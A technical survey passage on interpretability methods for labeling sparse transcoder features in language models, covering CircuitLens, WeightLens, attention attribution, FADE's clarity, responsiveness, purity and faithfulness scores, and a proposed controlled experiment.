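How much an attention head takes from each earlier token depends on the text. In the earlier worked example, feature B switched the target on through a head with an attention score of 0.8. If a more relevant token had drawn attention away from B's token and reduced its score to 0.05, B would have added only 0.135 to the target's input and the target would have stayed off. Liu and Deng calculated from the weights which features tend to attract each other's attention, but the text determines which of those features are present and compete.

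The words that drive a unit are often far from where it is active. Arora and colleagues picked 128 MLP neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated each neuron most, and measured how much of the activation came from each earlier token. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also appear far away. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction. Sparse features might behave more locally than raw neurons, but the same attention heads move information for both.

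### Finding the words behind an activation

CircuitLens starts by running the model on 24 million tokens of text and saving each feature's highest activation in every sample. The standard pipeline would keep only the strongest samples. These may all show the same use of a feature that has several, so CircuitLens draws 100 samples from the whole range of activations. It sorts them into 20 bins by activation, and each sample in a bin of n samples gets the weight

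$$w = \frac{1}{n^{0.9}} .$$

Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, but the weights largely offset this. For example, a bin of 10,000 weak samples has a total weight of about 2.5, and a bin of 10 strong samples has a total weight of about 1.3. The first draw is therefore only about twice as likely to come from the weak bin, even though that bin has 1,000 times as many samples.

For each sample, CircuitLens measures what every attention head contributed to the feature from every earlier token. It uses the earlier formula for paths through a head, but replaces the single upstream feature with $x_s$, the whole residual stream that the head reads at position s:

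$$a^{(h)}_{t,s}\;\big(e_j^{\top} W_{OV}^{(h)}\, x_s\big) .$$

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this version for tracing features by hand.

Gemma-2-2B has eight attention heads per layer, so a layer 21 feature in a 30-token sentence can receive such contributions from more than 5,000 pairs of head and token. CircuitLens keeps only the pairs whose contributions are outliers. It then masks all the text except the tokens in those pairs and the tokens on which the feature is active. For the citation feature, a long sentence might shrink to a bracket, a name, a year and a semicolon.

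CircuitLens can also trace how a feature affects the text the model generates. The model continues the text for up to 15 tokens after the position where the feature is most active, and CircuitLens calculates how much the feature contributed to the logit of each generated token. This calculation holds the attention patterns and normalization fixed at their values for that text. Features in early layers rarely contributed directly to the generated text, and when they did, they usually affected only the first new token. In deeper layers, the first new token still received most of the influence, but some features affected several tokens.

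### Grouping samples by their causes

A feature can be active for different reasons in different texts, and an explainer model given a mixture of these texts may write a vague label. CircuitLens tries to separate the reasons before prompting the explainer. For each sample, it lists the upstream features and attention heads that contributed significantly, and records how many tokens back each head attended. It drops contributors that appear in too few samples, since they are probably accidental.

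It then compares every pair of lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of contributors the two lists share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|} .$$

Here is an example with invented contributors:

| Sample | Contributors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine feature, arm feature, joint feature, a head looking one token back |
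| 2 | Medicine feature, arm feature, joint feature |
| 3 | Medicine feature, joint feature, the same head looking one token back |
| 4 | Medicine feature, dash feature |

Samples 1 and 2 share three of four contributors, so their similarity is 0.75. Samples 1 and 3 also have a similarity of 0.75, and samples 2 and 3 have 0.5. Sample 4 shares only the medicine feature with the others, which gives it a similarity of 0.2 with sample 1 and 0.25 with samples 2 and 3.

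The clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups the samples by these similarities. It starts a group wherever a sample has enough close neighbors, extends the group through neighbors of neighbors, and marks isolated samples as outliers. Nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance. Golimblevskaia's team set the maximum distance between neighbors to 0.7 and the minimum number of samples to three. If distance is 1 minus similarity, samples 1 to 3 form a group, and sample 4, whose nearest neighbors are 0.75 away, is an outlier.

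In the last step, an explainer model describes each group from the masked fragments. It is prompted to look for repeated words, punctuation and positions before considering what the fragments mean, and to answer "No concept found" if it finds no pattern. The model then merges the group descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words. With five groups, each gets about six words, so the final label can lose distinctions that the clustering found.

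### Features that their active tokens don't explain

Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (L12F619) is active on tokens that refer to something the text has already mentioned, or something that a word like "the", "this", "former" or "latter" presents as familiar. A good label would describe this kind of reference, whatever the topic of the text. We can see the pattern in the words that drive the feature through attention. If we read only the active tokens, the feature looks incoherent, because the samples within each group have something in common but no general pattern connects the groups.

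One reason to be cautious about the label is that "the" comes before nouns in almost any English text. We could test the label by replacing "the" with "a" in these samples and checking whether the feature's activation falls. Golimblevskaia's team also split its text into single sentences, so the feature might depend on mentions in earlier sentences more than these samples can show.

The generated text matters more for L21F91. This feature mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", although the words it is active on, such as "on" and certain verbs, suggest a label about grammar. In one sample, the text up to the active token ends with "shall be conducted on", and the model continues with "the basis of the results". In another, the text ends with "is proposed", and the model starts a new sentence about a mechanism that "is based on" something. Here the phrase comes several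 tokens after the verb, so a method that checked only the next token would miss it.

The medical feature L21F612 shows why it helps to separate the groups. In its anatomy group, the feature is often active on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the", but the text the model generates next is more informative. For example, the model continues "flexion in" with "knee". A second group of samples has upstream features for dashes and for expressions like "first-in-first-out". A third contains abbreviations and symbols such as "@", mostly in medical text. According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, methods that use only the strongest activations almost always describe only the dominant use of a feature like this.

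### How many groups does a feature have?

The average number of groups varies a lot between layers. The last column of the table gives the number of transcoder features active on a typical token.

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Average groups per feature | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 70–88 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 70–88 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 21 | 2.95 | 13 |

Golimblevskaia and colleagues interpret the high number in layer 7 as a sign that its features have several meanings. The low number in layer 0 is less informative, because layer 0 features have no upstream transcoder features and can differ only in what their own layer's attention heads contribute. The transcoders also differ, and a feature that is active more often has more chances to be active for unrelated reasons, so part of the difference between layers 7 and 12 may come from the transcoders rather than the language model.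 Layer 12 also had the largest share of features whose samples were all outliers.

The number of groups also depends on the clustering settings. One feature is active on color words and sometimes on materials, especially in descriptions of clothing. With a maximum distance of 0.7, CircuitLens put white clothes in one group and green or black containers in another. It treated white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. With a maximum distance of 0.8, all the samples formed one group, which the researchers thought gave a clearer interpretation. In the invented example, the same change would put sample 4 in the group with the others.

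For this color feature, the standard pipeline had already produced a similar label, "description of colors associated with clothing and objects". Masking and clustering add little when the active tokens show what a feature represents.

Contributors that appear on nearly every list are another problem. Three features, L6F2267, L7F3099 and L8F3099, contributed to most samples for both L21F612 and the color feature. The researchers could not interpret them and suspect they may compensate for errors in the transcoder. CircuitLens's filter removes rare contributors but keeps these common ones. If all three were on every list in the invented example, samples 2 and 4 would share four of seven contributors. Their similarity would rise from 0.25 to 0.57, and sample 4 would join the group even at the stricter setting. Also filtering out the most common contributors might separate the groups better.

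### Active patches and causes in images

The CircuitLens cases are individual examples. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) tested more directly whether tracing a feature's causes works better than looking at where it is active. It used SAE features from a CLIP image model, where attention can make a feature active on one patch because of something in another.

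The CaFE method traces an activation back through the model to the image patches that contributed to it. A feature named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but the activation came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature also needs a frowning face to activate. Another feature, for roaring faces, needs eyes and a nose because an open mouth alone isn't enough to activate it.

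To test the method, Han's team started with a blank image and added the original image's patches one at a time. The feature's activation recovered much more when they added the patches with the largest traced contributions first than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. Tracing helped slightly even for features whose active patches already matched their meaning. This supports labeling a feature from the patches that cause it to activate, although the team didn't test whether the resulting labels were better.

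Han's team checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand to find those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. They found few before layer 9, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, so the active patches were still a reasonable guide to most of these features. The rate could be higher in language models, where a feature can be active on "and" because of a medical term earlier in the sentence, but the team left text to future work.

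### When the driving word hides the reason

CaFE traces an activation back to the input, but CircuitLens stops at the token that a head attended to. Earlier heads may already have added information to that token's position. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh. An earlier head had moved features for Zambia to that position from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

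If a head like this one caused a feature to activate, CircuitLens would probably keep the word "a" and mask "chikumbuso", the word that explains the activation. Labels for the features active on "a" could solve the problem, but CircuitLens gives its explainer only words, not feature labels. Tracing contributions back to the input tokens, as Arora's team did, might also find the right word.

CircuitLens also can't explain why a head attended to a token. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When *Circuit Tracing* applied attribution with fixed attention to this prompt, the graph traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended to it. A label based on such a graph might be "repeats an earlier name", which leaves out the role of "Aunt".

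*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In the Sally example, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" from the calculation of where these heads attend, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

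Sometimes the attention head matters more than the word it attends to. Kamath's team asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. The yellow question activated a feature for plausible properties, and the red question activated a feature for statements that don't fit. Both features received strong input from features on the word "banana", but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing yellow with red in what these heads compare was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". Labels that listed only the words driving each feature would include "banana" for both.

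A full explanation has to include why the head ignored the other tokens, and with this method the researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. The number of possible paths through several heads also grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, Kamath's team used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, which meant giving up the simple connections through MLPs that transcoders provide.

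### The price of using real text

CircuitLens takes much more computation than reading weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured the cost on one A100, a data-center GPU with 40 GB of memory:

| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Saving activations for all layers, done once | 5 |
| Finding causes and groups for 1,000 features | 8 |
| Tracing effects on 5 generated tokens for 1,000 features | 4 more |
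| Tracing effects on 15 generated tokens for 1,000 features | 12 more |

At these rates, finding the causes for all of Gemma-2-2B's roughly 426,000 transcoder features would take about 3,400 GPU-hours. Tracing 15 generated tokens as well would bring the total to about 8,500 GPU-hours, or nearly a year on one GPU. Much of that extra work would be wasted in early layers, where effects rarely reach past the first generated token. Checking only that token takes no extra GPU time.

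The connections also depend on the text researchers choose. CircuitLens labels scored higher when the samples came from the strongest activations in a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, although that comparison changed both the amount of text and the sampling method. Like other methods that rely on text, CircuitLens can't label dead features, and it would miss the whitespace tokens that keep the newline feature off.

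CircuitLens still needs an explainer model. WeightLens can do without one because its labels are lists of tokens, but a pattern like the one behind L12F619 has to be described in words. Masking makes that easier by removing most of the irrelevant text, but if it also removes relevant words, the explainer can't recover them.

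## Do connection-based labels beat labels from activating text?

Connection-based labels score better than labels from activating text on some published measures and worse on others. WeightLens labels are more useful for writing text that activates a feature, but they cover less of what the feature responds to. This comparison used one model and probably included only the roughly one-third of its features that WeightLens can label, which seem to be the easier ones. CircuitLens outperforms competing methods more clearly when it has as much text as they do. No published experiment has tested whether an explainer model writes better labels when it is told what a feature's neighbors mean.

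### Four scores for a label

The scores come from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring how well a label fits a feature. A second language model, the evaluator, does the writing and judging. Suppose a feature labeled "construction cranes" fires on the word "crane", but more strongly for the bird than for the machine.

Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. The evaluator writes sentences that fit the label, and the score compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary sentences:

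$$G = \big|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big| ,$$

where $P(a_c > a_n)$ is the probability that a sentence that fits the label activates the feature more strongly than a comparison sentence does. The score is 0 if each kind wins half the time and 1 if one kind always wins. Sentences about construction cranes nearly always contain the word "crane", so this label would score close to 1.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to real sentences. The evaluator rates each sentence 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it fits the label, and the calculation leaves out the doubtful 1s. Suppose 500 sentences remain, with 10 about construction cranes, 20 about the birds, and 470 that don't activate the feature. Each construction sentence activates the feature more strongly than 470 of the 490 other sentences, so the probability is 0.96 and the score is 0.92.

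Purity uses the same rated sentences to check whether the strongest activations all fit the label. It is calculated as average precision, which is much stricter. We sort the sentences from strongest to weakest activation and, at each construction sentence, calculate what share of the sentences so far are about construction. Bird sentences fill the first 20 places, so the first construction sentence gives 1/21, the last gives 10/30, and the average across all ten is 0.21.

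Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more text that fits the label:

$$F = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0} .$$

Here $R_0$ is the share of the model's continuations that fit the label when the feature is at zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength tested. If construction cranes appear in one continuation out of 50 with the feature at zero, and in two out of 50 at the strength that gives the highest share, the score is 0.02.

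So a label with nothing false in it can get two scores above 0.9, one of 0.21 and one of 0.02. Puri and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in an SAE feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" and is labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the label is close to the real concept, but clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing.

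### The labels in the comparison

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared their methods with two sets of labels from activating text. One set came from Neuronpedia. They could not find documentation of its exact procedure, but it seems to follow OpenAI's pipeline. The other set came from MaxAct\*, a version of that pipeline from the *FADE* paper. To avoid outliers, MaxAct\* samples from the 1,000 sentences that activate a feature most strongly, rather than using only the top few.

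| Labels | Text used to make them | Sentences per feature |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct\* | 2.3 billion tokens | 15 of the 1,000 strongest |
| WeightLens | None | None |
| CircuitLens, small dataset | 24 million tokens | 100 from the whole range of activations |
| CircuitLens, large dataset | 2.3 billion tokens | From the strongest activations |

Both datasets and the test sentences come from the Pile, a public text collection, though the test sentences are from a separate part of it. This may give MaxAct\* and CircuitLens a small advantage over WeightLens, which uses no text.

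Five of the six researchers who proposed WeightLens and CircuitLens had also worked on FADE, so largely the same people designed the new methods, the scores and one of the baselines, MaxAct\*. MaxAct\* wasn't a weak baseline, though. They had tuned its prompts with the help of FADE, and on SAE features its labels had a mean clarity of 0.57, against 0.43 for Neuronpedia's. Other researchers have also adopted all four scores, with their own implementation, in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which studies labels written in a structured language.

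### WeightLens against the baselines

The WeightLens comparison used about 250 transcoder features from each of ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. Each cell lists the mean scores for WeightLens, Neuronpedia and MaxAct\*, in that order.

| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.60 / 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.67 / 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.47 / 0.60 / 0.63 |
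| 7 | 0.65 / 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.42 / 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.29 / 0.54 / 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.47 / 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.67 / 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.80 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.68 / 0.73 |
| 21 | 0.71 / 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.73 / 0.74 |
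| 23 | 0.67 / 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.66 / 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.61 / 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.61 / 0.65 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity and the lowest purity in every layer. Its clarity averaged 0.63, against 0.50 for MaxAct\*, and its purity averaged 0.54, against 0.67. On responsiveness, WeightLens was ahead only from layer 12 onward, and MaxAct\* was slightly ahead in the four earlier layers, though Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe WeightLens as generally ahead.

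The paper gives no margins of error. If the difference in score between two labels for the same feature has a standard deviation of about 0.4, the mean difference over 250 features has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. With that margin, nearly all the gaps in clarity and purity between WeightLens and MaxAct\* are real, but most of the gaps in responsiveness could be noise.

Purity is low because WeightLens lists tokens that activate the feature on their own, and many features also fire on text that contains none of those tokens. The researchers cite the "receptor" feature, which also responds to plotting code, as an example.

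Adding the tokens that a feature promotes lowered clarity in all ten layers, from an average of 0.63 to 0.56. This is probably because the evaluator then writes sentences around words that the feature promotes rather than words that activate it. Faithfulness, where knowing a feature's outputs should help, stayed at about 0.04. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the input and output tokens as a short description, clarity rose to 0.59.

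### Which features did they score?

WeightLens found at least one token that passed its single-token test for 32.7% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 58.8% in GPT-2 small and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share drops in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama but not in GPT-2. The researchers suspect the drop occurs because Gemma and Llama handle token positions differently from GPT-2. They published scores only for Gemma.

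A feature without any surviving tokens has no WeightLens label to score, so the 250 or so features scored per layer presumably all had one. The Neuronpedia scores support this. Neuronpedia's labels have lower mean clarity in the CircuitLens comparison than in the WeightLens comparison in layer 12 (0.14 vs. 0.28), layer 18 (0.42 vs. 0.58) and layer 21 (0.36 vs. 0.50), but exactly the same mean clarity in layers 4, 10, 15 and 23. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used the same features in both comparisons for those four layers, and that in the other six the CircuitLens comparison included features that WeightLens can't label.

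If so, the features WeightLens can label are easier for other methods too. Golimblevskaia and colleagues make a similar point, saying that Neuronpedia's labels are also worse for the features where WeightLens finds nothing, and that most interpretable features respond to particular tokens. This is a reasonable defense of WeightLens's low coverage, since other methods also struggle with the features it skips. But the comparison is still unfair, because testing only features on which one method has already succeeded would favor that method even if those features were no easier than the rest.

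The result also changes a lot if features that WeightLens can't label count as zero. WeightLens has a clarity of 0.63 on the 32.7% of features it labels, so it would average about 0.21 over the whole model. MaxAct\* averaged 0.39 in the six layers where the sample seems to be broader. Zero is too harsh, since anyone using WeightLens could label the remaining features from activating text. But those features include most of the ones that depend on context, which are the hardest to understand by other means.

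### Does clarity reward token lists?

The evidence is mostly against the worry that a list of words is simply easier for the evaluator to follow than a description. Puri and colleagues tested two kinds of word list on SAE features. Lists of the ten tokens that a feature promotes most had a clarity of 0.38, and lists of words that were unusually common in its activating text had a clarity of 0.42, both well below the 0.57 of MaxAct\*. The WeightLens lists still had higher clarity than both baselines in every layer after GPT-4o mini turned them into ordinary descriptions.

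The single-token test is a more serious problem. Every token in a WeightLens label has already activated the feature by itself, and a sentence written for the label "receptor" will almost certainly contain "receptor". WeightLens labels have therefore already passed an easier version of the clarity test, while MaxAct\* labels were not tested beforehand. Some or all of WeightLens's lead in clarity could come from testing the labels rather than from reading the weights.

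Puri and colleagues had found a similar result with labels for neurons. The labels came from an explainer model that another group had trained to score well at predicting activations. They had slightly higher clarity than MaxAct\* labels but much lower responsiveness and purity.

Researchers could easily run a control experiment by taking candidate tokens from the activating text instead of the weights, applying the same single-token test, and scoring the lists of tokens that pass. If these lists matched WeightLens's for clarity, the use of connections would explain little of its high scores, though it would still avoid the work of collecting text. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

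Low clarity can also come from the feature rather than its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested, without using labels, how reliably features fire. For each of 2,061 features in a large SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. Of the 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

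Human judges compared 62 new passages that had failed to activate their feature with the originals, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable". Passages that did activate the feature got that rating 83% of the time, so the quality of the new passages doesn't explain the failures. Even a perfect label would have low clarity for a feature that responds so inconsistently to similar passages. WeightLens labels only features that fire on a token by itself, so its sample probably contains fewer of these unreliable features than a random sample would, which is another reason to expect higher scores on that sample.

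### What low faithfulness means

Faithfulness was 0.07 or lower for every method in the first nine layers tested, and between 0.09 and 0.15 in layer 25. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to the features rather than the labels. A residual stream SAE decomposes the whole stream, whereas a transcoder feature contributes only part of one MLP's output, and other parts of the model can compensate for a change in it. They suggest changing groups of features or whole circuits instead.

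Earlier results fit this explanation. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Puri and colleagues measured a mean faithfulness of about 0.17 for features of a residual stream SAE and 0.01 for MLP neurons. Transcoder features score closer to the neurons, as we would expect, since both write to the residual stream in the same way.

We can't tell from scores this low which labels are better. With the settings in *FADE*, the model writes 50 continuations at each strength, so one extra match adds 0.02 to the score. The score also uses the best result from six nonzero strengths, which turns chance matches into positive scores. If 1% of continuations fit a label no matter what the feature does, choosing the best of six would give an average score of about 0.02, as high as most scores in the middle layers.

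The faithfulness score is also a poor match for the labels. It measures whether the concept in the label appears in the output, but a label can correctly describe what activates a feature that promotes something else. For example, the label "events" would score badly for the feature that fires on events and promotes units of time. The output test from Gur-Arieh's team would probably be more sensitive, because its judge only has to choose among three sets of texts.

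### CircuitLens with less text and more

CircuitLens depends on text, so it was tested with both datasets. The table gives averages over the same ten layers. The CircuitLens rows are for the version that also traces a feature's effects on generated text.

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
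| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| The same, with WeightLens tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The last row is the best evidence in the paper that connections help. CircuitLens and MaxAct\* used the same 2.3 billion tokens and both sampled from the strongest activations, yet CircuitLens had higher clarity in all ten layers. The gap ranged from 0.10 in layers 12 and 25 to 0.33 in layer 0. Unlike WeightLens, CircuitLens achieved this without lower purity. Tracing the effects on generated text made little difference, since clarity was 0.60 without it.

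However, CircuitLens differs from MaxAct\* in more than its use of connections. It splits the samples into groups, calls the explainer model once for each group, and uses a different prompt. That prompt includes an instruction to name a token exactly if it dominates the samples, which should help clarity. Puri and colleagues measured how much such details matter for MaxAct\* on SAE features. Showing the explainer 50 sentences instead of 15 raised clarity from 0.57 to 0.60, and including five worked examples in the prompt instead of none raised it from 0.53 to 0.60. These effects are much smaller than the average gap of 0.19, so the masking or the grouping probably contributes too. To be sure, we would need to test a version of CircuitLens with the same prompt and number of groups but randomly chosen masked words.

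With the small dataset, CircuitLens matched the clarity of MaxAct\* using about a hundredth of the text, but its labels scored far lower on responsiveness and purity. The researchers call these labels competitive, which is true only of clarity. They also believe that sampling from the whole range of activations gives a truer picture of a feature than sampling from the top. These scores don't support that, but they don't refute it either, since the amount of text also differed.

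Adding WeightLens tokens raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.51, but the gain varied widely by layer. It averaged 0.13 in layers 4, 10, 15 and 23, where the sample seems to contain only features that WeightLens can label, and 0.04 in the other six. Clarity rose from 0.42 to 0.65 in layer 23 and didn't change in layer 18. So the tokens help a lot for features that have them, at least when text is scarce. The paper doesn't report the effect of adding them on the large dataset, where CircuitLens might already have found most of them in the text.

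### Rivals that use neither connections nor examples

Newer methods may make this comparison less important. *SAEVerbalizer* trains a language model to describe a feature directly from its decoder vector. For every feature, the model gets the same instruction to name a concept. At one layer, the method adds the decoder vector to the residual stream at the last four tokens of the prompt, scaled to a fifth of the stream's typical norm. Training changes only the later layers, which learn to turn the added vector into the right description.

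The best version uses Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 training examples. A judge model found that this version's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56.1% of 1,000 features that had especially reliable labels and weren't used in training. Without the training, agreement was 1.2%. The trained version also worked on a second SAE for the same layer without further training. But agreement was much lower with smaller models and in late layers. It was 24.5% for layer 53 of the 27B model.

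These results can't show that *SAEVerbalizer* beats labels from activating text, because its model was trained on such labels and graded against them. The judge was also lenient and accepted any description strongly associated with the reference label. In a few cases, the new description looks better. For a feature that always peaks on the word "forever", Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model answered "forever". A fair comparison would score both kinds of label with something like FADE, but nobody has done this yet. Nobody has tested the method on transcoders either, and their decoder vectors may reveal little about what activates a feature.

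The researchers also checked how reliable Neuronpedia's labels are by reading the activating text for 200 random features from an SAE for layer 31 of the same model. They saw no coherent pattern for 155 of the features. Of the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Gemma-2-2B's transcoders may have better labels than this, but Neuronpedia's labels are still a weak baseline.

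### What would a fair test look like?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to isolate the value of neighbors' labels. In the closest work, Arora and colleagues compared several ways of grouping neurons, but not descriptions with and without information about neighbors. Patel and colleagues did not show their model the connections between features.

Their results even suggest that the connections may not add much. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, their automatic groups were about as easy to interpret as the human ones. Given a description of a group, a judge model identified the text that activates the group's features with 81.7% accuracy for automatic groups, 81.8% for human groups and 54.7% for random groups. But groups with a clear common theme do well on this test whether or not their features work together in the model.

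An experiment that could settle the question would use the same explainer model and the same features under four conditions:

| Condition | Activating text | Neighbors' labels and connection strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Yes | None |
| Neighbors only | No | Correct |
| Both | Yes | Correct |
| Both, shuffled | Yes | Correct strengths, with labels from other features |

The shuffled condition matters most because extra material tends to make labels longer, which may already have inflated some scores in the earlier comparison of output-based labels. If correct neighbors improve the labels and shuffled ones don't, the explainer must be using what the neighbors mean. If both help equally, the improvement doesn't come from the neighbors' meaning. To look plausible, the replacement labels should come from features in the same layers that are active about as often as the real neighbors.

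The features should be a random sample that includes those without any WeightLens tokens. All four conditions should have the same limit on label length, and either all or none of the labels should go through a test like the one in WeightLens. Clarity, responsiveness and purity would test the input side. A three-way choice like Gur-Arieh's would test the output side better than faithfulness, perhaps with small groups of related features changed together. If the difference between two labels again varies by about 0.4 from feature to feature, detecting an average improvement of 0.05 would take about 500 features.

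Adding neighbors' labels may well make the results worse. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the passages they gave their language model, the new passages it wrote were less likely to activate the feature. They thought this was because the descriptions were sometimes too general. Labels for neighboring features come from the same kind of pipeline and have the same faults, and some neighbors would be included only because of interference.

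Most of the materials for the experiment are already public. Neuronpedia has labels for Gemma-2-2B's transcoder features, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues released their WeightLens results for every feature in all three models they studied.
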